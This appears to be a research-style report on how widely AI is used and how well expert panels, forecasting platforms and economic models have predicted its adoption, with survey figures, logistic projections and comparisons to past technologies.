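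Surveys of workers also define AI use broadly. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* reports a Gallup poll in which use at work rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in early 2026. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) notes that the 50% includes people who use AI only a few times a year, and that just 13% used it daily.

International figures mostly come from AI companies' own records. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* puts ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide at under 400 million in January 2025 and nearly 800 million that August. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude by its share of the world's working-age population. The result was 4.57 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, which means Singapore had about 23 times as many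 conversations per working-age person as Nigeria. But this measure leaves out other chatbots, and a few heavy users can raise it as much as many light ones.

### Why uptake was fast

Appel and colleagues note that the personal computer took 20 years from its mass-market launch in 1981 to reach most American homes, and that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate AI reached in two. They say AI spread faster because it is useful, runs on existing digital infrastructure, and lets people simply type or speak a request. People already had the phones, computers and connections they needed, whereas early mobile phone companies had to build a network first.

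Most people also paid nothing. In March 2026, 31% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, but only 7% said they had a paid subscription, including subscriptions paid for by an employer or school. Unlike the videophone, chatbots also didn't need a critical mass of users, because a person could get an answer from one even if nobody else used it.

Software companies also added AI to programs people were already using. Of those who had used Microsoft's Copilot, 61% had used it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word or Excel.

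The comparison with the personal computer is a little unfair, since AI's users had already spent years buying the equipment they needed. A forecaster who applied the computer's growth curve to chatbots would have greatly underestimated early use. But fast uptake of a free product is weaker evidence of demand than fast uptake of one people pay for. A household that paid for a computer presumably expected to use it often, while someone who tries a free chatbot may only be curious.

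### Wide use and intensive use

Most people who use AI don't use it much. Ipsos asked people who had used it in the past week about the day when they used it most. On that day, 62% used it for one or two quick tasks, and only 6% relied on it heavily or used it repeatedly throughout the day.

Data from the Real-Time Population Survey show both how many workers use AI and how much they use it at work. The share of workers using it each week grew from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours assisted by AI grew from 4.1% to 6.3%. If these users work average hours, AI assisted about 14.5% of their hours at the start and 16% at the end. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from new users and one quarter from more use per person.

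Estimates of time saved differ more than estimates of use. The same survey found that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week for each weekly user. CCIA reports that the 47% of workers who use AI on the job save about six hours a week. Both figures rely on workers' own estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used four waves of the survey to find out which tasks people use AI for. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that worker's occupation, according to a government database. Workers marked the tasks they did, then those they regularly used AI for.

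Adoption was "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. Two out of five tasks had adoption above 20%, and none exceeded 70%. People who do very similar work therefore often differ in whether they use AI for it.

Bick and colleagues also compared actual use with exposure scores, researchers' estimates of how strongly AI could affect each job or task. Depending on the score, exposure explained 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and 7% to 44% across tasks.

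Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their exposure scores predicted, perhaps because they had modest technology skills or had to follow compliance and data privacy rules. People in some jobs with low scores used it more than predicted, especially if they had a lot of autonomy. A forecaster who treats exposure as the upper limit of adoption will therefore overestimate use in some jobs and underestimate it in others. Bick and colleagues cite a study of German workers in 2024 that also found that exposure predicted use only moderately well.

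AI companies' chat logs can't easily fill the gap. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the government database lists that task. In other jobs, editing is part of a larger task, such as preparing a legal document. The software that sorts conversations usually can't identify the user's occupation, and the logs contain nothing about people who don't use AI.

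People may use AI more as they gain experience. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied AI to more tasks, and that workers whose main tasks suited AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes some effort at first, but each further use is then easy. They also found that factors that probably affected adoption only at work predicted use outside work, which is hard to explain just by enthusiasts starting earlier and using AI for more things.

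### Use without trust

In the Census survey, 35.1% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI to find information. Only 13.8% of adults in AI-using households, or about 8% of all adults, said they trusted the information. This means that more than three quarters of adults who used AI to find information, or lived with someone who did, did not say they trusted it.

The level of trust that surveys find depends on how researchers ask. In a 2025 YouGov survey, 43% of AI users said they "somewhat trust" AI. Someone who chose that answer might not agree with a plain statement that they trust the information AI gives them.

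It can make sense to use AI even if one doesn't trust its answers. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes without AI. With AI, getting an answer takes 1 minute and checking it takes 2, but 20% of the answers are wrong, and the user then has to do the task without AI. The average time is 3 minutes plus 20% of 10, or 5 minutes, which is half the original time. If checking takes 9 minutes instead, the average is 12 minutes, and AI is not worth using. Distrust may therefore limit which tasks people use AI for more than it limits how many people use it. That would fit the low adoption Bick and colleagues found in some work involving care or safety, where mistakes can make someone liable.

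The Census survey asked about trust only in households that already used AI, so its figures don't rule out an effect of trust on adoption. In the Pew survey, majorities of non-users gave privacy and possible inaccuracy as reasons for not using AI, although the most common major reason was lack of interest, at 60%. These answers don't show how many people would start using AI if it became more accurate, because someone who doubts the accuracy of chatbots may also have no interest in them.

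YouGov found that avid users trusted AI more, with 82% trusting it at least somewhat. As with online shopping, using AI may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more.

A poor opinion of AI in general doesn't seem to keep people from using it. In the Pew survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, but only 14% of them thought AI would be good for society over the next 20 years and 48% thought it would be bad. Few non-users said they avoided chatbots for fear of being judged, so social disapproval appears to have been a minor obstacle.

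### A projection with three ceilings

The two Epoch AI polls are enough to fit a logistic curve, but only if the forecaster supplies the ceiling. On such a curve, the ratio of current users to people who will eventually become users but haven't yet is multiplied by the same factor in every equal period. With a ceiling of 60%, the ratio was 8/52, or 0.154, in March 2026 and 19/41, or 0.463, in August, so it tripled in five months. At that pace, it will be 6.54 in August 2027:

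$$0.463 \times 3.01^{12/5} = 6.54, \qquad 60\% \times \frac{6.54}{7.54} = 52\%$$

Ceilings of 35% and 85% also fit both polls exactly:

| Ceiling | December 2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 | August 2027, with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 27% | 30% | 34% | 32–35% |
| 60% | 32% | 38% | 52% | 46–56% |
| 85% | 34% | 42% | 65% | 54–73% |

The last column assumes that each poll was as precise as a random sample of 1,500 people. With that precision, the true figure could easily have been anywhere from 6.6% to 9.4% in March and from 17% to 21% in August. Extending the curve over another year magnifies small errors in the polls. The range for the 35% ceiling is narrow only because that curve has almost levelled off by then, which is not evidence that this ceiling is more likely.

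The two polls also don't show that the logistic curve is the right one. A straight line through them gives 45% in August 2027, while constant percentage growth gives an impossible 151%. Growth must slow at some point, but two polls are too few to show when.

These projections apply only to Epoch AI's measure. By Pew's measure, daily use was already 24% in February 2026, so a forecast of 34% for August 2027 would mean much slower growth.

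### Evidence that could narrow the range

More polls would help, but the next one can't simply be added to the earlier two as a third data point. In the October wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the highest answer was "5 or more days", which includes people the earlier polls would have put in a lower group. That wave began a monthly series, so forecasters will soon have a new set of figures they can compare with each other.

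If a poll with the old question found 38% in February 2027, it would rule out the 35% ceiling. It would still be compatible with ceilings of both 60% and 85%, because those two curves differ by only 4 points on that date and sampling error could explain a gap that small.

The number of people who use AI at all also limits near-daily use. If 65% of adults still used AI weekly in August 2026, as other surveys found in May, 29% of those weekly users used it almost every day. For near-daily use to reach a ceiling of 35% of adults, that share would have to rise to a little over half. A ceiling of 60% would require 92%, and a ceiling of 85% would require many more people to start using AI. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*, only 34% of people aged 30 to 49, the age group with the highest daily use, used chatbots daily in February 2026, as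 did 7% of people aged 65 and over.

Non-users' plans suggest that many of them won't start using chatbots soon. Gottfried and colleagues found that 21% of non-users thought it at least somewhat likely that they would use one within a year. If exactly those people started, and nobody stopped, use would rise from 49% to about 60% of adults. But in Juster's 1964 survey, households that had said they wouldn't buy a car made nearly half of the car purchases. People can also start using AI without planning to, when a company adds it to a program they already have.

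Following the same people over time would provide the best evidence. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes a dataset of recorded ChatGPT activity from 5,000 Americans between December 2022 and December 2025. Researchers could use it to see whether people who start with one day a week gradually move to six. But everyone in the dataset also used ChatGPT in 2026. Because it leaves out people who had quit by then, it would make use look more lasting than it is. A panel that included them could show whether people who started in 2023 are still using AI more each year or have settled at a day or two a week. If they have settled, a ceiling of 85% would be hard to defend.

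## Whether forecasts of AI adoption account for these factors

Surveys of current AI use can't show how widely AI will eventually be used, so anyone who forecasts use in 2030 has to judge what will help or hinder adoption. Expert panels and forecasting platforms discuss many of the right influences, including unreliable answers, workplace habits and improving products. They rarely mention security. They also almost never estimate how much an obstacle reduces adoption, so readers can't tell how much the forecast would change if that obstacle disappeared.

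### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. The institute also surveys the public and a group of "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Experts receive $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy and good explanations, and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

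For most quantities, each expert gave a median and a range with a 50% chance of containing the outcome. The table shows the middle expert's median for three kinds of AI use in the United States:

| Quantity | Starting value shown to experts | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2.0% (September 2024) | 8% | 18% | not asked |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% (July 2025) | 10% | 15% | 30% |
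| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% (late 2024) | 7% | 20% | not asked |

The panel also forecast that AI would assist 4% of work hours at the end of 2025. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, except on driverless cars, which they expected to make only 8% of trips by 2030. The public expected AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2030.

These medians hide a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the experts put the 2030 share of work hours at 9% or less, and another quarter put it at 30% or more. Murphy and colleagues also combined all the experts' probability distributions into one, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Its variance has two parts:

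$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within experts} + \text{variance between experts' means}$$

The total variance is 22², or 484, and 53% of it comes from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts. If the experts had all agreed on the same central figure, the standard deviation would still have been 16 points.

### Work hours and a starting value that was too low

The panel's work-hours question depends on future editions of the survey run by Bick and colleagues. In that survey, the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Assuming steady growth, the share was about 5.7% at the end of 2025. The panel's forecast of 4% was therefore too low, with an error ratio of 0.7.

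But the experts expected faster growth than there was. The starting value they saw, 2.0%, came from an early version of the survey paper, and the researchers later revised that estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts therefore expected the share to double in 15 months, but it rose by about 40% in 13 months. Berg Insight's smart home forecast for 2021 also started from a wrong figure, a count that was too high, which made the forecast too high.

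The revision also makes the 2030 forecast hard to interpret. If the experts were thinking in multiples, 18% meant nine times the starting value, so starting from 4.1% would raise the forecast to about 37%. If they were adding percentage points, the corrected forecast would be about 20%. If they had worked out directly which jobs could use AI, 18% might need no correction.

Two simple projections from the survey results give some idea of how demanding the forecast is:

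| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median | 8% | 18% |
| Straight line through the two survey results | 9% | 13% |
| Constant percentage growth | 10% | 24% |

So LEAP's figure for 2027 looks slightly low. Its figure for 2030 requires the share to rise by more percentage points each year, but not to grow at a faster percentage rate.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, could make this measure misleading. One panellist asked whether an AI that turns a five-hour brief into 30 minutes of work has assisted with five hours or half an hour. Suppose a lawyer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing briefs. If a chatbot helps throughout those 10 hours, AI assists with 25% of the lawyer's hours. If an agent writes the briefs instead, and the lawyer spends one hour checking them and the other nine on work without AI, the share is 2.5%. LEAP's forecast could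 therefore turn out too high because AI became more capable than the experts expected.

### The 80% figure in the AI Index

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), contains a much higher forecast. The highlights of its chapter on public opinion cite LEAP's data and state that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of American work hours by 2030.

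The correct number is 18%. Murphy and colleagues give it in their abstract, summary and detailed results, and only about a tenth of their experts had a median above 40%. The main text of the AI Index chapter also gives 18% for 2030 and reports a gap of 8.2 percentage points between experts and the public. That gap fits 18%, since the public's figure is 10%, whereas 80% would make it 70 points. The same text also misprints LEAP's figure for 2027 as 18% instead of 8%.

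### AI companions

LEAP's forecast of daily companionship is almost a straight line, rising by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points a year from 2025 to 2040, though few products spread so steadily. The line probably comes from taking the middle of many different forecasts, some in which use levels off early and others in which it grows rapidly later, so it doesn't necessarily show the growth that any one expert expected.

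A British survey suggests that the starting value depends on the wording of the question. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of all respondents, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In the American poll that LEAP used, 16% had ever used AI for companionship, but 6% did so daily. Respondents to that poll decided for themselves what counted as companionship. LEAP's rules also allow a poll that asks about emotional support and social interaction, so different wording could move the result towards or away from 15% even if behaviour stayed the same.

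Panellists disagreed mainly about social norms. Those with low forecasts expected most people to find an AI companion unfulfilling, or to regard relying on one as a failure. Those with high forecasts expected the stigma to fade, especially among people who had grown up with talking software. Some panellists also thought that suicides possibly linked to AI companions would reduce trust and lead to regulation.

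The product may change too. The British study compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. Most people who used AI for companionship used a general-purpose chatbot, so they didn't have to buy a special product or tell anyone they wanted one. That removes one obvious source of embarrassment, but forecasters still have to estimate how many people will use a chatbot for companionship every day.

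### What happened to the mathematics forecast

LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved problems at the time, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

In 2026 AI solved or helped to solve two of them. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a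 language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. Some of them may also have been forecasting the prize itself, which the Clay Institute can't award until at least two years after a solution appears. But the panel's other forecasts of AI's abilities were also low. Its median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 31% at the end of 2025, and the actual best score was about 41%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast of 33% on a coding test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%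 soon after the survey closed.

The pattern continued in the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026. Experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of that year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

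The same panel therefore underestimated AI's abilities but overestimated how fast AI use at work would grow from the starting value. So far, use hasn't closely followed ability, so AI solving a famous problem early isn't by itself a reason to raise every adoption forecast.

### The AI Digest survey

Revenue is an exception, since it grew even faster than AI enthusiasts expected. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, most of whom followed AI closely. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

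| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

As with LEAP, an outdated starting value contributed to the revenue error. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on August 2024 data for OpenAI, but the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the stated figure, and it reached 4.8 times the end-of-year total. If respondents took the stated figure as current, about half of the error on a logarithmic scale came from the starting value and half from underestimating growth.

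Respondents who explained their revenue forecasts mostly extended past growth, often at a rate of two- to threefold a year. They didn't separate new customers from heavier use or higher prices, so we can't tell from the forecast which of these they underestimated. A company's revenue can double because a few programmers run agents all day, even if the number of adults who use AI stays the same.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. One respondent, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

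The survey's only forecast about a social reaction was the share of people who would name technology as the country's most important problem, and it was three times too high. A few respondents expected job losses and safety fears to push the share above 5%. But this measure can miss opposition to AI, because people can dislike AI or refuse to use it and still be more worried about prices or crime.

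### Open forecasting platforms

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024) gives a combined estimate, from 20 forecasters in late 2024, that 84% of American remote workers will hand AI systems tasks of more than an hour at least three times a week in 2030. On a broader question, Metaculus' *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily* gives an estimate of 71.4% for 2029, from 12 forecasters.

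The second figure, 71.4%, is far above the 13% that Gallup found in February 2026, up from 4% in 2023, according to *AI at Work, Quantified*. Even if every worker eventually uses AI daily, a logistic curve through Gallup's two figures reaches only about 44% in August 2029. If daily use levels off at 50% of workers, the curve reaches 34%. Reaching 71.4% would require much faster growth than in the years when chatbots first became popular.

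On a related Metaculus question, *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be*, 41 forecasters expected better models and AI inside ordinary software to increase daily use. But they also listed two obstacles: older employees' resistance, and jobs in construction, restaurants and hospitals that can't rely heavily on AI. One thought the spread of the personal computer suggested 30% by 2030, less than half the neighbouring question's estimate for 2029. Some noted that people may stop calling familiar features "AI", so reported use could level off while actual use grows.

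These estimates come from few people, as does the estimate from Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a market in which traders bet play money on LEAP's question. Its prices imply a median of about 25%, compared with LEAP's 18%. With so few traders, a single confident one can move the price, and the price doesn't show the traders' reasoning.

### Economic models with an assumed adoption rate

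Economists who forecast AI's effect on output also have to assume how much of the economy will use it. A simple version of the calculation is:

$$\text{gain in output} = \text{share of work AI could do} \times \text{share of that work where firms use it} \times \text{cost saving}$$

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). In his calculation, AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4% on that 4.6%, productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the decade. Because these figures are multiplied together, raising the share of profitable tasks from 23% to 46% would double the productivity gain.

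The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar calculation but lets adoption rise gradually. In 2025 it projected that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Neither figure is a forecast of how many people will use AI, and either could prove accurate even if the estimates of adoption and savings behind it were wrong, because the errors could cancel out.

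In a survey by Bick and Blandin, workers using generative AI reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours, although AI assisted only 1 to 5% of those hours. If they had turned all of that time into extra output, the gain would already have been about twice the total Acemoglu forecast for ten years. They probably didn't, since people can also spend saved time on a longer break or a more polished document.

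In models like these, distrust, social norms and security can affect the forecast only through the adoption share, which the modeller usually takes from cost data or the history of other technologies. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* judge adoption less formally. They expect total American employment to be 1% higher in 2027 and 4% lower in 2035, and one of them cites slow adoption as a reason for the small early effect.

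### AI computers, wearable assistants and shopping agents

Some market-research forecasts for particular AI products have already been wrong. Gartner defines an AI PC as a personal computer with a built-in chip for running AI models. In September 2024 it predicted that manufacturers would ship 114 million AI PCs in 2025, or 43% of all PCs. By August 2025 it had cut its estimate for the year to 77.8 million, or 31%.

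Even an accurate count of AI PCs wouldn't show how many people use AI on them. A buyer who replaces an old laptop may get an AI chip because most new models have one. People who use chatbots over the internet don't need the chip.

Wearable assistants have done worse. Humane's AI Pin clipped to a user's clothes and answered spoken questions. It cost $699, plus $24 a month for a subscription. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year and had received about 10,000 orders. That hope was not an independent forecast, but investors and suppliers had to plan around it. The pin also had to compete with the phones its buyers already carried. Humane stopped selling it in February 2025, when the company agreed to sell much of its business to HP.

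Forecasts for shopping agents, which choose or buy goods for a customer, differ by much more. In 2025 McKinsey estimated that agents could handle up to $1 trillion of American retail sales in 2030, while Morgan Stanley's range was $190 billion to $385 billion. Americans now spend about $1.3 trillion a year online, according to the Census Bureau, so McKinsey's upper figure is about three quarters of current online sales. The two firms may be counting different things, since an agent can influence a sale by recommending a product without the customer trusting it to spend money.

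The choice of definition will affect how forecasts are scored. Suppose half of online shoppers use an agent, which influences half of their spending but pays for only a tenth of the total. The agent's share of online sales is 25% if all the spending it influences counts, and 5% if only the purchases it pays for count. Forrester's forecasts for 2004 were much more accurate about how many households would shop online than about how much each would spend, and a forecast for shopping agents also needs both the number of users and the spending per user.

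### Which factors the forecasters considered

The table covers only forecasts published with reasons. It leaves out the market-research figures because a headline total doesn't show which obstacles its publisher allowed for. A factor is "modelled" if it changes the forecast through an explicit calculation, and "mentioned" if the forecasters discussed it without estimating its effect. For LEAP's work-hours forecast, the table includes the reasons the experts gave on a separate question about barriers.

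| Forecast | Social norms | Trust | Security | Infrastructure | Price decline | Product change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted work hours (LEAP) | mentioned | mentioned | absent | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned |
| Daily companionship (LEAP) | mentioned | mentioned | absent | mentioned | absent | mentioned |
| Driverless rides (LEAP) | mentioned | mentioned | absent | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned |
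| Daily use at work (Metaculus, 41 forecasters) | mentioned | absent | absent | mentioned | absent | mentioned |
| AI companies' revenue (AI Digest) | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Productivity (Acemoglu) | absent | absent | absent | absent | modelled | absent |

The entries for LEAP, Metaculus and AI Digest are based on selections or summaries of forecasters' reasons, so individual forecasters may have considered other factors too. But a factor that shaped many forecasts would probably have appeared.

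LEAP came closest to measuring the obstacles. It asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each of nine barriers had significantly slowed adoption "relative to popular expectations" in 2025:

| Barrier | Experts' median |
|---|---|
| Unreliable AI; difficulty of integrating it into organisations | 40% |
| Regulation; poor data; cultural resistance | 30–35% |
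| Cost; too few uses; lack of skills; a wider social backlash | 20–25% |

This question is useful for studying forecasting errors because a barrier that everyone had already allowed for shouldn't count. But the answers are predictions of the panel's future opinions, and LEAP didn't connect them with the work-hours forecast. An expert could predict that 40% of the panel would blame unreliability without estimating how many hours of use it would prevent. The public gave lower figures than the experts for integration (20%) and unreliability (25%), perhaps because fewer of them had tried to install AI in a large organisation.

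Security isn't among the nine barriers, and privacy appears only as a limit on the data available for building AI. That omission may matter little for a chatbot that helps rewrite a letter, but an agent with access to someone's email and bank card can do more damage if it makes a mistake or a criminal tricks it. The law limited what early online shoppers could lose if a thief used their card. Forecasters of shopping agents would need to ask who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing with the customer's permission.

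Some forecasters try to predict objections from people who aren't customers. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that scores its own predictions, had predicted that a film made largely with AI would win praise from audiences and provoke a backlash. An AI short film did win a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to show it. The report had also predicted that local opposition to data centres would affect the 2026 American elections. Opponents won some primaries, but the effect on the November results was still unclear when the report was published. Like bystanders near someone wearing smart glasses, residents near a data centre can be harmed by a product they don't use.

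### The argument over speed

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan also co-authored LEAP. The essay distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the work of building useful products, and the time that people and organisations need to change what they do. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing and regulation to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

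Bick and Blandin, however, found that use of generative AI at work had spread as fast as the personal computer did after its first mass-market launch, and that overall use had spread faster than either the computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison counts someone who tries a chatbot once a week the same as a heavy user, and that a computer was expensive while a chatbot can be free. AI assists only a small share of work hours, which supports their reply.

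People who expect faster change argue that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could help to install itself. LEAP's panellists suggested that a very capable agent would need little "hand-holding", and might learn a company's systems and connect them without a long software project. Firms that refused to use it would lose business to firms that used it, or investors might buy and reorganise them. Others pointed out that employees don't have to look for AI when it is added to their email and word processor.

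The panel's sceptics answered that large organisations struggle to change even with software they understand, and that projects to replace a company's main business system often fail. An agent may be able to write the code that connects two databases, but a manager still has to decide who may see the data and who is responsible for mistakes. Employees who expect the new system to replace them have little reason to help. Competition can shorten these delays, though less in a hospital or government office than in a software company.

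Falling prices help only to the extent that price is what holds people back. Suppose a task takes a worker 30 minutes, which costs the employer $20. An agent can do it for $5, and the worker then needs 10 minutes, or $6.67, to check the result:

| | Running the agent | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $5.00 | $6.67 | $11.67 |
| The agent becomes 90% cheaper | $0.50 | $6.67 | $7.17 |
| Checking falls to 2 minutes | $5.00 | $1.33 | $6.33 |

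Cutting the agent's price by 90% lowers the total cost by only 39%, and making the agent more reliable at the old price saves more. Price cuts affect the number of chatbot users even less, since most people already pay nothing. But they could still greatly increase the number of tasks that businesses give to agents, and therefore revenue and intensity of use.

Both sides can cite real growth. Revenue rose almost fivefold in 2025, but the share of work hours that AI assists rose by only about half between late 2024 and mid-2026. A small number of heavy users could produce both results. To find out whether agents are speeding up diffusion, researchers could track offices where AI has long been able to do much of the work but rules and old software have kept its use low. If agents solve the integration problem, use should rise fastest in those offices. Continued growth mainly among programmers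 and people who can choose how they work would support Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation.

### Which past products are fair comparisons

The earlier case most similar to chatbots is video calling after smartphones became common. People already owned the equipment, the service cost them little or nothing, and they could use it for some occasions and not others. The Picturephone is a poor comparison because it needed a critical mass of users, which chatbots never did. One LEAP panellist compared AI companions with Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily by 2021. That comparison is doubtful for the same reason, since each new Facebook user gave their friends a reason to join, and a new user of an AI companion does not.

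Online shopping is a fair guide to the gap between trying a service and relying on it. Another panellist used it as an example of people overestimating technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run. The panellist wrote that a 1995 forecast that online sales would exceed 5% of retail by 2000 would have been much too high, but that the same figure would have been too low for 2010. In fact, the online share was still slightly below 5% in 2010. The general point may be right, but the example shows how easily people can remember a successful technology as having spread faster than it did.

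Shopping agents are more like online groceries, where the customer lets someone else choose, and Windows Phone, which needed other companies' support. A shop that earns money from advertisements on its website may not want agents that skip them. None of the five consumer products closely matches agents at work, because a household can adopt a phone without reorganising a company. Electric motors and business software are better comparisons for that reorganisation. The mobile phone still shows why forecasters shouldn't assume that agents will keep their current price and faults.

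AI devices need separate comparisons too. An AI PC is like a smart oven, in that people get one when they replace their old one and may never use it as intended. A pendant or wristband that records conversations is closer to smart glasses, and forecasters should survey the people around the wearer as well as likely buyers. A smart speaker is a better comparison for a device that has no camera and does one useful thing as soon as its owner plugs it in. Smart speakers sold well, but most owners used them for music and timers, so an accurate sales forecast for such a device could still be a poor guide to how people use it.
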